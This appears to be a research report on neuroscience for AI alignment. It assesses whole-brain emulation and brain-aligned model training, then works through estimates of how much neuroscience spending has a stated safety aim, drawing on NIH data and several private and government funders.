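To emulate a brain, researchers would first preserve it, image it in enough detail to see individual connections, and map which neurons connect to which. This map is called a connectome. They would then need recordings from living neurons to learn how each type of cell responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience. Finally, they would run the combined model on computers and compare its activity and behaviour with those of real animals. A faithful human emulation could serve as a trusted AI system, or people could study it to understand human values and build them into other systems.

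Researchers have come furthest with the fruit fly, whose brain has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. One team used the fly's wiring map to simulate its whole brain with very simple model neurons, and the simulation reproduced circuit activity behind feeding and grooming. This clearly counts as emulation research because it combines a whole-brain map with a working simulation, even though the fly is not a target for AI alignment.

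Mammal brains are far harder to map. Correcting the computer's tracing of the fly's neurons took about 33 person-years. Mineault and colleagues cite an estimate that the same job for a mouse would take 300,000 to 1 million person-years and use more than 97% of the project's budget. Researchers hope to give each neuron its own molecular barcode, so that a microscope can identify the cell at every point along its length and people have much less to correct. Mineault and colleagues think that researchers could map a human brain in under ten years if barcoding works.

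A map would still leave out much of what a brain does. It shows which cells connect, but often not how strongly, and not the rules by which connections change. Neurons also communicate through chemicals that spread beyond the connections. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and scientists have had its wiring diagram for decades, yet its neural signals travel along routes that the diagram does not predict. These gaps matter for alignment because a person's judgement depends on details of brain chemistry, as the effects of alcohol and severe sleep loss show. An emulation with slightly wrong chemistry might reason fluently but lack the good character of the person it copied.

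A simulation of part of the mouse visual cortex is a borderline case. The researchers modelled about 230,000 neurons, roughly 50,000 of them in biophysical detail. They also built a version with only simple neurons and got consistent results. Comparing the two helps researchers decide how much detail an emulation needs. But the model represents a typical piece of cortex rather than one animal's brain, and a result about vision may not hold for motivation or memory.

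Intel's Loihi 2 chip shares only vocabulary with brain emulation. Engineers call it neuromorphic, or brain-like, because its artificial neurons communicate in brief spikes and use little energy when idle. It could run many kinds of program, but it doesn't reproduce any particular brain or help anyone learn what a human emulation should contain.

Even a successful emulation programme might finish too late to affect how people build advanced AI. *NeuroAI and Beyond* estimates that a coarse model of the mouse brain is feasible within five years, a primate model in ten and a functional human model in twenty. It also notes that some leaders in AI predict artificial general intelligence (AI with human-level ability across most kinds of thinking) within a few years. If those leaders are even roughly right, developers will have settled how such systems work before anyone can run a human emulation.

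AI could speed up the research, especially the tracing and modelling. But people would still have to preserve, stain and image a great deal of tissue, and a careful team would test the whole procedure on animals before destroying a human brain to scan it. Checking that an emulation stays faithful would also take time, because learning and personality develop over months.

The first emulations would probably be expensive to run. If a human brain has 100 trillion connections and a simulation stores 20 bytes for each, the simulation would need 2 million gigabytes of fast memory, or 25,000 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 per chip per hour, one emulated person would cost $50,000 an hour. Better methods could greatly lower this figure, but ordinary AI systems would be getting cheaper too, and a living expert costs far less.

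Emulation would therefore matter most if governments held back other kinds of AI long enough for it to catch up. Suppose researchers still need 12 months when such a pause begins, and the pause has a 1 in 12 chance of collapsing each month. The pause then has about a 35% chance of lasting long enough. Earlier research that saved one month would raise this to 38%. If the pause were sure to last years, or sure to collapse within weeks, saving a month would make no difference.

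Advocates can rightly reply that a human emulation would be a uniquely complete record of human values. But AI developers can already learn about values from an enormous body of human writing and by questioning living people, neither of which requires destroying a brain. There is also no direct evidence yet that emulation preserves values, because no one has emulated any mammal's brain.

A detailed map of the mouse hypothalamus might help Byrnes and others identify the circuits behind social drives long before anyone emulates a human. A coder who expects emulation to come too late, and so gives wiring maps a low weight, should check whether the maps deserve a higher weight for what they show about reward.

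### Representation comparison

Brains and AI systems have no parts that correspond one to one, so researchers cannot compare them neuron by neuron. Representational similarity analysis instead compares patterns of similarity among their responses. Researchers show the same images to a person and an AI model and record how each responds. For the person and the model separately, they calculate how different the responses to each pair of images are, often as one minus their correlation. They put each set of results in a table called a dissimilarity matrix, then calculate how well the two matrices agree.

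Suppose that the images show a dog, a wolf, a car and a bus. Four images make six pairs:

| Pair | Difference in the brain | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Car and bus | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Dog and car | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Dog and bus | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Wolf and car | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Wolf and bus | 1.0 | 0.8 |

If the researchers rank the pairs in each column and correlate the ranks, they get about 0.31, where 1 would mean both columns put the pairs in the same order. The largest disagreements involve the wolf, which the model treats as more like the car than like the dog. Perhaps the photographs of the wolf and the car both had snow in the background. A model that relies on backgrounds may do well on familiar pictures but fail badly on new ones, so this kind of comparison could matter for safety.

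To act on the comparison, developers can add a penalty to the model's training:

total loss = task loss + k × mismatch with the brain

The loss is the score that training is meant to reduce, and k sets how much weight the match with the brain gets relative to the task. Developers then have to test whether the new model performs better on unfamiliar inputs, because a closer match does not guarantee that it will.

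The best evidence for a benefit comes from vision, and much of it relies on human behaviour. In experiments with a dataset called ClickMe, people clicked on the parts of an image that helped them recognise it, and researchers trained vision models to attend to the same parts. Mineault and colleagues report that these models relied less on fragile visual details and better resisted some adversarial attacks, which are changes to an image that people don't notice but that cause a model to misread it. The models also more closely matched recordings from neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. This work clearly counts as safety-relevant neuroscience because the researchers changed an AI system, compared it with a brain and measured a property that matters for safety.

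In other experiments, researchers retrained large vision models using people's judgements about which images are most alike. The models then learned better from a few examples and performed better on unfamiliar data. Clicks and similarity judgements are cheap to collect, so these results support funding research on human perception more than funding brain scanners. The results also concern robustness, the ability to keep working when conditions change, but a system that recognises everything a person recognises could still pursue a harmful goal.

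Researchers have recently applied the idea to language, using actual brain recordings. Moussa and colleagues fine-tuned three families of speech models on fMRI scans of people listening to stories, a technique they call brain-tuning. According to Mineault and colleagues, the models then matched language-related brain regions better and improved at tasks that depend on meaning. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) extended the approach by training on several people's scans at once. This required a fifth as much fMRI data and improved the match with brain activity by up to 50%. The gains carried over to new brain datasets, and the models again improved at tasks involving meaning.

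Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, did the reverse, making models worse at predicting brain activity. They used fMRI scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio show. The language models were BERT, GPT-2 and a version of Llama with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), all small by current standards.

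Each model kept learning to predict words while an extra component tried to predict the reader's brain activity from the model's internal state. Merlin and Toneva reversed the training signal that this component sent back, so the model learned to discard whatever made predicting brain activity possible. For comparison, they trained other models the same way but with the brain scans shuffled, which left no real link between text and brain activity to remove.

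Merlin and Toneva then tested the models on more than 200 language datasets. Overall, the models that had lost brain-related information did worse, especially on grammar and meaning. The difference was statistically significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with the *Harry Potter* scans, and the results with the radio stories were inconsistent. When the researchers trained models to predict brain activity more accurately, the models also improved at language, most clearly on grammar and meaning.

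The paper concludes that a match with the brain is necessary for strong language ability. Its results also fit a more modest interpretation. The brain of someone reading a story responds to grammar and meaning, so a model that discards everything related to that response will probably lose some of its knowledge of grammar and meaning too. The shuffled scans cannot rule this out, because they contain no usable information about the text.

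The study is a borderline case for a neglectedness estimate. "Brain alignment" in this literature means how accurately researchers can predict brain activity from a model's internal state, not whether the model does what its users intend. Merlin and Toneva mention the hope that brain-aligned models will be safer, but they measured language ability. Their result would help with AI alignment only if someone later showed that the same training makes models more honest, more predictable or easier to control.

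Research on typing by thought shares only vocabulary with safety-relevant neuroscience. Surgeons implant electrodes in a paralysed person's brain, the person imagines writing by hand, and a neural network turns the brain activity into text. A paper on this work may discuss neural representations and how well a network decodes them, but the finding helps the patient communicate and doesn't change how other AI systems are designed.

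Evidence from the vision field also suggests that matching the brain more closely will be difficult. Brain-Score is a public benchmark that ranks AI models by how well they predict brain activity. Mineault and colleagues found that scores on nine of its visual datasets had barely changed in six years, while models had improved rapidly on most other tests. Models that became very good at classifying images even began to match the brain less well.

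One problem is that very different models can score about the same. In one language study, a model trained to predict the next word and a model trained to translate German into English predicted listeners' brain activity equally well. Researchers therefore cannot infer from a high score what the brain is trying to achieve, which they would need to know to copy its goals. Mineault and colleagues recommend new benchmarks designed to distinguish between rival models, so a grant for such a benchmark could be more relevant than another paper reporting a slightly higher score.

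### Similar science for more capable AI

*NeuroAI and Beyond* shows how much of this research people would want even without an interest in alignment. It grew out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation held in August 2025 for about seventy researchers and programme managers. According to the paper, current AI cannot handle the physical world, stops learning once training ends, and uses too much energy and data. Its proposed remedies draw on much the same neuroscience as those of Mineault and colleagues. For example, Mineault and colleagues recommend simulating the whole mouse cortex with simple model neurons, and the workshop paper proposes a coarse model of the whole mouse brain.

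The aims differ most clearly over motivation. Byrnes wants to give AI systems social drives so that they will care about people. *NeuroAI and Beyond* suggests that robots may need internal goals, like a toddler's desire for food and comfort, so that they can explore and learn on their own. An experiment on how the hypothalamus produces such drives might help engineers build machines of either kind, and faster progress towards independent machines could itself be a downside.

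The workshop paper does address safety. It proposes robots that withdraw by reflex from damaging contact, and control systems whose lower layers have mathematical guarantees while the upper layers learn. A long-term hope is for robots that can recognise the ethical and safety features of their own actions. A short passage on ethics warns that systems able to model emotions could manipulate people, and that regulators will find it hard to certify machines that keep learning. But these are a small part of a programme whose main goal is better AI. Mineault and colleagues, by contrast, say they prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing what AI can do.

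Under the subject rule, a grant to model the mouse brain counts the same whichever paper inspired it. A coder can separate the two aims by looking at what the researchers plan to measure. Two teams could record the same neurons and build the same model, but one might then test whether a robot learns faster, and the other whether it gives up a reward to avoid harming a companion. Only the second test would show an alignment researcher whether the drive copied from the brain works as hoped.

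## Adding up neuroscience spending

To apply the subject rule or the weighted rule, an estimator needs a list of brain research grants and their dollar amounts. The most useful list comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Its grants appear in a database called RePORT, and anyone can search the individual records with a tool called RePORTER. Other governments, charities and companies publish less, so any world total combines a fairly firm American figure with rough guesses about everyone else.

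Published estimates of annual neuroscience spending range from $0.5 billion to $20 billion, and almost none of this money funds work with a stated safety aim. The estimates differ mainly because the people who compiled them counted different things.

### How NIH sorts its grants

NIH does not set a budget for neuroscience. Its institutes fund projects on subjects such as ageing, mental health and drug abuse, and NIH works out afterwards how much money went to each topic. Since 2008 it has done this with a text-mining system called Research, Condition, and Disease Categorization (RCDC).

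NIH's *Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2026) describes how NIH assigns projects to categories. NIH scientists define each category with a list of terms and concepts, which software then uses to find matching projects. The definitions cover all kinds of research on a topic, from basic science to clinical trials and social research.

RCDC is therefore a subject rule applied by software. It treats the same words the same way at every institute, so its categories are more consistent than if each institute sorted its own grants. But matching words doesn't show whether a study of dopamine would be useful to an alignment researcher.

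One project can match several categories. The dopamine and cocaine study from the earlier example would probably fall under neuroscience, substance abuse and basic behavioural science. Adding up those three categories would count the study's $400,000 a year three times.

Adding up NIH's spending categories can count the same project twice, as its dementia figures show. NIH's *Estimates of Funding for Various Research, Condition, and Disease Categories (RCDC)* (2020) lists $2,240 million for Alzheimer's disease and $515 million for related dementias in fiscal year 2019 (October 2018 to September 2019). These add up to $2,755 million, but NIH's combined figure, which counts each project once, is $2,398 million. Projects worth the remaining $357 million must be in both categories, so simple addition overstates the total by 15%.

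Most combinations of categories have no such figure, so the possible error is much larger. In 2019, NIH reported $9,468 million for neurosciences, $6,954 million for brain disorders and $3,296 million for mental health. If every project in the other two categories also counted as neuroscience, the combined total would be $9,468 million. If the categories had no projects in common, it would be $19,718 million. The only way to find the actual total is to download the list of projects in each category and count each project once.

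In the same table, neuroscience funding grew by about $3 billion between 2016 and 2019, while funding for Alzheimer's and related dementias grew by $1.4 billion. If nearly all dementia research counts as neuroscience, that increase accounts for almost half of the growth in neuroscience funding. Very little of the dementia money would have paid for work on values or social drives.

### Searching for a subtopic such as reward

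None of the 292 categories in the 2020 table covers reward or motivation, nor does any of the 16 new categories that NIH (2026) lists for fiscal year 2025. NIH's category for machine learning and artificial intelligence ($585 million in 2019) is not a good proxy for safety-relevant spending, because a medical agency mostly funds software that helps people study or treat disease.

An estimator who wants a total for reward has to search RePORTER for it:

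1. Choose one fiscal year and limit the search to the neuroscience category.
2. Search titles, abstracts and project terms twice, once with broad terms (reward OR dopamine OR motivation) and once with narrow ones ("social reward" OR "social motivation" OR "parental care").
3. Export the records and group the rows that belong to the same project.
4. Read a random sample of the projects and work out what share is relevant.
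5. Write down the date, the exact terms, the filters and the total, because NIH adds and corrects records and the same search may give a different answer later.

The broad search will pick up much research on Parkinson's disease, and perhaps a training grant that mentions a "rewarding" career. The narrow search will miss a study of the same circuit if its abstract names only the brain region, such as the nucleus accumbens. The two totals therefore give rough upper and lower figures, and the estimator has to read abstracts to get a more accurate one.

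Grouping the rows matters because one project can have several rows in the database. NIH RePORTER's *FY24 IC SUPPORT FOR THE NEUROSCIENCE FORUM* records $100,000 that NIH paid to the National Academy of Sciences in 2024. A second record shows another $25,000 for the same forum, under the same contract and in the same year. The estimator should add the two amounts but count one project. The record numbers end in 1 and 3, so there may well be a third payment. The estimator should also consider whether a forum belongs in a total for research.

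Suppose the broad search finds projects worth $600 million, and the estimator has time to read 100 of them. Large projects contribute more to the total, so the estimator samples projects in proportion to their cost, which makes a $2 million project four times as likely to be chosen as a $500,000 one. The share of relevant projects in the sample then estimates the relevant share of the money. If 15 of the 100 are relevant to social drives, the estimate is 15% of $600 million, or $90 million.

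With a sample of that size, a 95% interval runs from about 9% to 23%, or from $56 million to $140 million. The two ends are only 0.8 points apart on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale. A day or two of reading would show whether NIH spends tens of millions or many hundreds of millions on the subtopic.

### What the published totals include

The most careful public total comes from The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site. *Establishing a baseline* (Mesa, 2025) adds up NIH grants in the neuroscience category, which rose from $4.2 billion in 2008 to $10.5 billion in 2024, an average increase of about 6% a year. Neuroscience's share of the money NIH gives to outside researchers also grew, from 17.3% to 28.4%.

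Mesa's total includes grants from every NIH institute, not only those with "neurological" or "mental" in their names, but it leaves out research by NIH's own staff. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that about 82% of NIH's budget goes to outside researchers and about 11% to its own. If neuroscience spending follows the same split, in-house research adds about $1.4 billion, bringing NIH's full neuroscience spending in 2024 close to $12 billion.

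One expert Mesa interviewed attributes the growth to changes in NIH's research priorities, including the BRAIN Initiative, a programme that began in 2013 to develop new tools for studying the brain. Another points to the growing burden of neurological disease. Disease seems to be the larger cause, since even at its peak of about $680 million, the BRAIN Initiative's budget was only about a ninth of the $6.3 billion increase.

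World totals are much less certain. A 2022 estimate, written to interest philanthropists in neurotechnology, put government and non-profit spending on neuroscience at about $20 billion a year. It included NIH at $5 billion to $10 billion, American military research and the European Research Council at around $100 million each, Chinese research at hundreds of millions, and several large institutes and charities.

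These items add up to only about $12 billion, even with NIH at the top of its range and Chinese research close to $1 billion. The remaining $8 billion or so of the $20 billion estimate has to come from unlisted funders, such as the national research agencies of Japan, Germany and Britain. That is plausible, but nobody has published a total for them. The $20 billion figure is described as a reasonable lower bound in one place and given a margin of error of 25% either way in another.

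This uncertainty matters little for a neglectedness estimate, because the difference between $12 billion and $25 billion is only 0.6 points on 80,000 Hours' scale. Spending months on the budgets of European research councils would barely change the result.

The same 2022 estimate put spending on neurotechnology at about $4 billion a year. Neurotechnology was defined as tools that observe or change the nervous system directly, such as brain implants and scanners. The figure covers tools for the brain and spinal cord but excludes drugs. About half of the $4 billion comes from companies, whose spending is not included in the $20 billion for neuroscience. Governments and non-profits spend the other $2 billion or so, which is about a tenth of the $20 billion.

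The $2 billion for governments and non-profits is uncertain. The BRAIN Initiative supplied about $400 million of it and large non-profits about $300 million. Most of the remaining $1.3 billion would have to be Chinese government spending, for which the estimate gives a range from hundreds of millions to billions of dollars a year. The figure for companies, which make up the other half of the $4 billion total, relies on a single quarter of 2021, when investors announced about $850 million for non-drug technology for the brain and spinal cord. The estimate includes a 50% margin of error on the $4 billion, which seems about right.

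The lowest figure comes from a three-page summary of a long technical report on brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) puts world funding for "basic neuroscience" over the past 20 years at roughly $0.5 billion a year, without citing a source or defining the term. It also correctly describes this amount as about 1% of NIH's annual budget, so a misplaced decimal point seems unlikely.

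The $0.5 billion figure cannot be the total for basic neuroscience in the usual sense. NIH alone reported almost 20 times as much for neurosciences in 2019, and although that includes clinical research, it is hard to believe that only a twentieth was basic. The BRAIN Initiative invested roughly $4 billion over its first decade, according to *The BRAIN Initiative*, Weiler's interview with the neuroscientist Bill Newsome. That averages $0.4 billion a year from one programme in one country.

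The figure more likely covers only research that feeds directly into brain emulation, such as mapping connections, recording many neurons at once and simulating circuits. *Press & Media*, a page by MxSchons GmbH, the consultancy that coordinated the report, repeats the figure under a heading about how small and underfunded "the field" is, meaning brain emulation. On that reading, $0.5 billion a year is believable, though still rough, and quoting it as the world's spending on neuroscience would be a mistake.

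| Annual total | What it counts | What it leaves out | Neglectedness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | Neuroscience paid for by governments and non-profits worldwide, 2022 estimate | Companies | 1.4 |
| $10.5 billion | NIH grants in the neuroscience category in 2024, from Mesa | NIH's own laboratories and every other funder | 2.0 |
| $4 billion | Non-drug neurotechnology from all sources worldwide, 2022 estimate | Drugs and most basic research | 2.8 |
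| $0.5 billion | Unclear, but probably research that feeds into brain emulation | Most of neuroscience | 4.6 |

On 80,000 Hours' scale, someone who took the bottom row for the whole of neuroscience would score it 3.2 points too high.

### How many people work on brain emulation

The headcounts for brain emulation also seem to conflict. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates in its preface that fewer than 500 people worldwide are "actively dedicated to the direct objectives of brain emulation". According to the shorter summary, everyone who focuses specifically on brain emulation could fit in a single workshop room, and most workshop rooms hold a few dozen people.

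Both claims could be true if they describe different groups. Perhaps a few dozen people spend their careers trying to emulate a whole brain, and several hundred work on steps they regard as part of the same project. But MxSchons GmbH puts the workshop room and the figure of 500 on one page, as though they were the same claim. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons, the report's project lead, refers to "a few hundred researchers globally". The workshop room is therefore probably a figure of speech, and "a few hundred" is the better figure for an estimate.

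Zanichelli and colleagues' third and more important estimate is that the total is still below 5,000 when it includes people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. The 500 are roughly the people a purpose rule would include, since they share the aim of emulating a brain, though not necessarily for the sake of AI safety. The 5,000 are closer to what a subject rule would include. All of these figures are the authors' impressions. They admit that the numbers are hard to pin down, and they describe no survey or membership list.

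The headcounts also help check the $0.5 billion figure. Divided among 500 people, it would be $1 million each per year, which is a lot even for laboratories with expensive microscopes. Divided among 5,000, it would be $100,000 each, which is modest but possible as an average over 20 years. The figure therefore fits the wider group better, and an estimator shouldn't combine it with the smaller headcount.

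### Money that is easy to count wrongly

Double counting can happen between funders as well as between categories. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*, part of the programme's money consists of line items in the budgets of ten NIH institutes and centres, so adding the BRAIN Initiative to those budgets would count that part twice. Similarly, the Allen Institute for Brain Science spends about $100 million a year, some of which comes from NIH. The safest approach is to count money under its original funder and not again under the institute that receives it.

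Multi-year awards cause a different error. American research statistics often record obligations, which are legal commitments to pay. Instrument Business Outlook's *Federal R&D Obligations for the NIH Decline in FY24* notes that obligations may cover several years of funding and so can differ from what an agency spends in one year.

Suppose an agency has $100 million for new four-year grants that each cost $500,000 a year. If it pays for one year at a time, it can start 200 grants. If it instead uses half of the money to pay for all four years in advance, it can start only 125, because that half covers 25 grants at $2 million each and the other half covers 100. The database shows $100 million in both cases, so an estimator who sees that total spending hasn't changed should check whether the number of grants has.

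Large funding announcements can also overstate annual spending. The European Union committed about €1 billion to its Human Brain Project in 2013, but spread the work over roughly a decade. Neuralink, a company that makes brain implants, had raised $363 million by 2022, six years after its founding. That averages about $60 million a year, and the company may not have spent it all.

Grant databases miss most private research. Schons describes a project in which researchers from Harvard, Google and Janelia, a privately funded research campus in Virginia, recorded the activity of 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and then scanned the same fish's brain to map its connections. Such projects have cost more than $10 million since 2019. A search of NIH grants would find at most part of this spending, even though few projects are closer to brain emulation. Companies rarely publish their research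 budgets by topic, so it may be better to make a rough estimate of their spending from the number of staff and papers they have.

Chinese spending is uncertain. The 2022 estimate put ordinary research funding at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but it also mentioned billions for new research centres. The total could change several times over depending on whether buildings are included and how many years their cost is spread over. Exchange rates add to the uncertainty, because a dollar pays for more of a researcher's time where salaries are lower.

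Companies commit tens of billions of dollars a year to developing drugs for the brain and nervous system, so including this money could more than double the world total. But much of it is never paid, because companies owe it only if a drug succeeds. For example, a company might announce a $1 billion deal in which it pays $50 million now and the rest if the drug reaches the market. If the chance of success is about 15%, which is typical for such drugs, the expected payment is only about $190 million.

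Drug trials rarely help with alignment, so an estimator should leave drug development out of the main total and report it separately. Readers who disagree can then add it back.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Congress kept NIH's overall 2025 budget close to its 2024 level. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that $35.3 billion of its $48.5 billion went to grants, slightly more than in previous years. If neuroscience kept its 28.4% share of grant funding, it received about $10 billion.

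The difference between that figure and Mesa's $10.5 billion probably doesn't reflect a fall in spending. Mesa's figures for 2024 imply total grants of about $37 billion, which is more than NIH reports for 2025, even though NIH says the total rose that year. Mesa and NIH must have counted slightly different things as grants. Until someone repeats Mesa's method for 2025, the evidence supports only a range of $10 billion to $10.5 billion.

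NIH published its own 2025 figures by category in June 2026, using a new method meant to reduce double counting. NIH warns that some apparent cuts reflect the new method and not a real decrease. Where the new method changes a category's figure by 2% or more, NIH gives recalculated figures for 2023 and 2024 in parentheses. For those categories, comparing the 2025 figure with the 2024 figure in parentheses shows the real change. Comparing 2025 with 2022 or earlier mixes the two methods.

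The BRAIN Initiative's budget fell 53%, from about $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025. Most of the drop came in 2024, when the budget fell by about 40%.

The cut stems largely from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which gave the BRAIN Initiative extra money in amounts that were fixed in advance and varied from year to year. The Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* shows that the account for all NIH programmes under this law shrank from $1,085 million in 2023 to $407 million in 2024. Because the cut followed a schedule set years earlier, it is poor evidence that experts had found the research less promising.

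The loss of $359 million is about 3% of NIH's neuroscience grants and would change the score for neuroscience as a whole by 0.03 points on 80,000 Hours' scale. But the BRAIN Initiative pays for many of the tools that brain emulation depends on, including an effort to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Scored by itself, the programme became 0.65 points more neglected in two years, a change that an estimator who followed only the broad total would miss.

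Spending for 2026 and beyond is harder to estimate. The president's 2026 budget request proposed cutting NIH by 40.6%, to $27.9 billion (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Congress decides how much NIH receives, so an estimate should not count the proposal as spending. NIH has also stopped publishing estimates by category for the current and coming years, citing changes in the administration's priorities.

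The Cures Act supplement for the BRAIN Initiative ended with fiscal year 2026, on 30 September. Unless Congress adds new money, the initiative now depends entirely on what it receives through the budgets of its ten institutes and centres.

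## Adding up spending made for safety reasons

Under the purpose rule, a grant counts only if it has a stated safety aim, which excludes almost all of NIH's $10 billion a year. That leaves a few private funders, a British government programme that may include some brain research, and several much larger sums that arguably shouldn't be counted.

The first group spends roughly $2 million a year in total, plausibly between $0.7 million and $6 million. Adding Neuralink, the brain implant company, would raise the total to more than $100 million. An estimator therefore has to decide which entries qualify before refining the estimate for any grant.

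### From a proposal to a payment

Suppose a philanthropist announces $10 million for brain research on AI safety over five years. In the first year, they award $1.5 million in grants and pay out $900,000, holding back the rest until the researchers reach agreed milestones. A coder could enter $10 million, $2 million, $1.5 million or $900,000 for that year, and cite a document for any of these figures.

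Payments are the best measure of how much work is under way, but private funders rarely publish them, so an estimator usually has to start from an announced annual budget and treat it as an upper limit. Proposals belong in a separate list because nobody has agreed to pay for them.

Double counting is a risk here too, because the Foresight Institute regrants money from other donors, some of whom may also appear in the table.

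### The Foresight Institute's share for brain research

The Foresight Institute states its aims most clearly. It wants to use neuroscience and neurotechnology to make AI systems safer and to help people stay relevant as AI grows more powerful. The second aim covers brain-computer interfaces that improve how people work with AI, which may do little for alignment. Both aims count here because the purpose rule depends only on whether the money is meant to help AI safety.

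The amount is less clear. According to the Foresight Institute's *Guidelines and Policies* (2025), the $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year covers all of the programme's focus areas, of which neurotechnology is only one. Counting the whole sum as spending on safety-relevant neuroscience would overstate that spending several times.

Dividing each announced budget equally among its areas gives a rough history of the funding available per area. The programme began with $1 million to $1.2 million a year for three areas, or about $0.4 million each. In November 2024, *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants* listed a budget of $1.5 million to $2 million for four areas, or $0.4 million to $0.5 million each. If there were still four areas in May 2025, the larger budget allowed $1.1 million to $1.4 million for neurotechnology.

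The money for brain research has probably fallen since then. The Foresight Institute warned on its neurotechnology grant page that it was changing the programme's focus and would fund only a few exceptional projects in the third quarter. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme, which combines grants with office space and computing, offered around $3 million a year in total in an earlier call. The latest call, open until 31 October 2026, spreads its grants over about seven areas, including nanotechnology and insurance against AI risks. An equal split of $3 million would give each area about $0.4 million.

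The purpose of the grants is also harder to judge in the latest call. It lists whole-brain emulation under "AI-first science", which the institute describes as work that a good transition to advanced AI makes possible. That sounds like a benefit of safe AI rather than a way to achieve it, but the institute still scores applications partly on how much they would reduce existential risks from AI. Under the three-level test that aid donors use, a coder might give these grants a 1, which means a project has other main aims, whereas the earlier neurotechnology grants would have received a 2.

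Lists of grantees can be used to check the budgets. An earlier page from the Foresight Institute listed ten past neurotechnology projects as examples, at institutions including MIT, University College London and the University of Pennsylvania, but gave no amounts. If each project received the programme's typical grant of $10,000 to $300,000, the ten would total $100,000 to $3 million, spread over more than one funding round. This fits annual spending of several hundred thousand dollars better than several million.

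One past project adapted a debate-mapping website to chart the claims and organisations in neurotechnology. All of its funding counts under the purpose rule, although it involved no laboratory research or modelling. An estimator who wants to count only those two kinds of work should exclude such grants and say so.

A fair estimate of the present total is $0.3 million to $1.4 million a year. The upper end assumes that neurotechnology has kept its 2025 share, which is unlikely given the later calls.

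### The Amaranth Foundation and AE Studio

The Amaranth Foundation, a private foundation in New York, pays for safety work by employing someone to do it, so a search for grants would miss this spending. Patrick Mineault is the foundation's NeuroAI lead and works on using insights from neuroscience to make AI safer (*Patrick Mineault*, The Transmitter). The roadmap by Mineault and colleagues is the best-known result of this work.

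An estimator can estimate staff costs from salaries. Two AI safety non-profits had total expenses of 1.6 and 3.3 times their wage bills, so doubling the salary reasonably allows for taxes, benefits, offices and computing. If a senior researcher earns $200,000 to $300,000, the position costs $0.4 million to $0.6 million a year. The salary is an assumption, but even a large error in it would hardly change the total.

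The foundation's other support for brain research is harder to classify. Its founder, James Fickel, is among the backers of E11 Bio, a non-profit that develops cheaper ways to map the wiring of whole mammal brains. Convergent Research, the organisation behind E11 Bio, gives its aims in its *Focused Research Organization Portfolio* as accelerating neuroscience and improving human health. It doesn't mention AI safety there, so Fickel's contribution doesn't count under the purpose rule. But the Foresight Institute lists Andrew Payne, who runs E11 Bio, among its past grantees. A grant to him from a safety programme would count, even if it paid for the same work as Fickel's money.

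Fickel or the foundation may also have supported brain research specifically for AI safety. A range of $0.4 million to $3 million allows for a few such grants. The upper figure is a guess, and it makes up half of the narrow total's upper end, so an estimator should ask for the foundation's accounts first.

AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, raises a similar problem. In 2022, it had neurotechnology projects ready for donors to fund, such as open-source software for brain-computer interfaces, priced from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Those prices are for work the company could have done with outside money, so they don't show what anyone paid. AE Studio's own alignment research counts only if it draws on neuroscience and the company pays for it. Two or three people doing such work would cost around $1 million a year, so $0 to $1 million is a reasonable entry.

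### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a much larger fund. The fund's purpose is clearly safety. The institute's *Our priority research areas* asks for ways to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions and to design systems that don't attempt them. The remaining question is whether any of the money goes to brain research.

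The project launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. According to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners have raised the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and chose 60. It lists their fields as mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science "and more".

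Cognitive science is the study of how minds work, and much of it relies on behaviour alone. A study of how people judge one another's intentions, for example, might not use brain scans. Marcelo Mattar, who teaches psychology and neural science at New York University, has endorsed the project and argues that cognitive science offers essential insights into human intelligence. But an endorsement from someone in a neuroscience department doesn't show that a grant is for neuroscience.

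The three projects that the institute presents in detail concern an AI system that checks its own hypotheses, the economics of rules for AI, and more predictable training methods. None involves brain research. Surya Ganguli of Stanford, who co-leads the work on training, is also known for theoretical neuroscience, so anyone classifying grants by searching for neuroscientists' names would wrongly include his.

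Dividing the £27 million among the 60 projects gives an average award of at most £450,000, since the money may also have to pay for later rounds. Individual awards have ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If two of the projects studied the brain and each received £450,000 over two years, they would add £450,000 a year, or about $0.6 million. The entry is therefore $0 to $0.6 million. Entering the full £27 million would count funding for alignment research that doesn't study the brain.

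### The narrow total

| Funder | What counts | Stage of the money | Low, $ million a year | High, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresight Institute | Its neurotechnology and brain emulation grants | Announced budget, divided by area | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Amaranth Foundation | A research position, and possibly grants with a safety aim | Estimated from salary, plus an allowance | 0.4 | 3.0 |
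| AE Studio | Any alignment research that draws on neuroscience | Estimated from staff | 0 | 1.0 |
| UK Alignment Project | Up to two awards for brain research | Awarded, if they exist | 0 | 0.6 |
| Total | | | 0.7 | 6.0 |

As a single figure, $2 million is proportionally about midway between the low and high estimates. It scores 9.4 on 80,000 Hours' scale, while the low estimate scores 10.3 and the high one 8.4. That range is wide for a field with so few funders, and it could narrow a great deal if two or three of them replied to an email asking what they paid last year.

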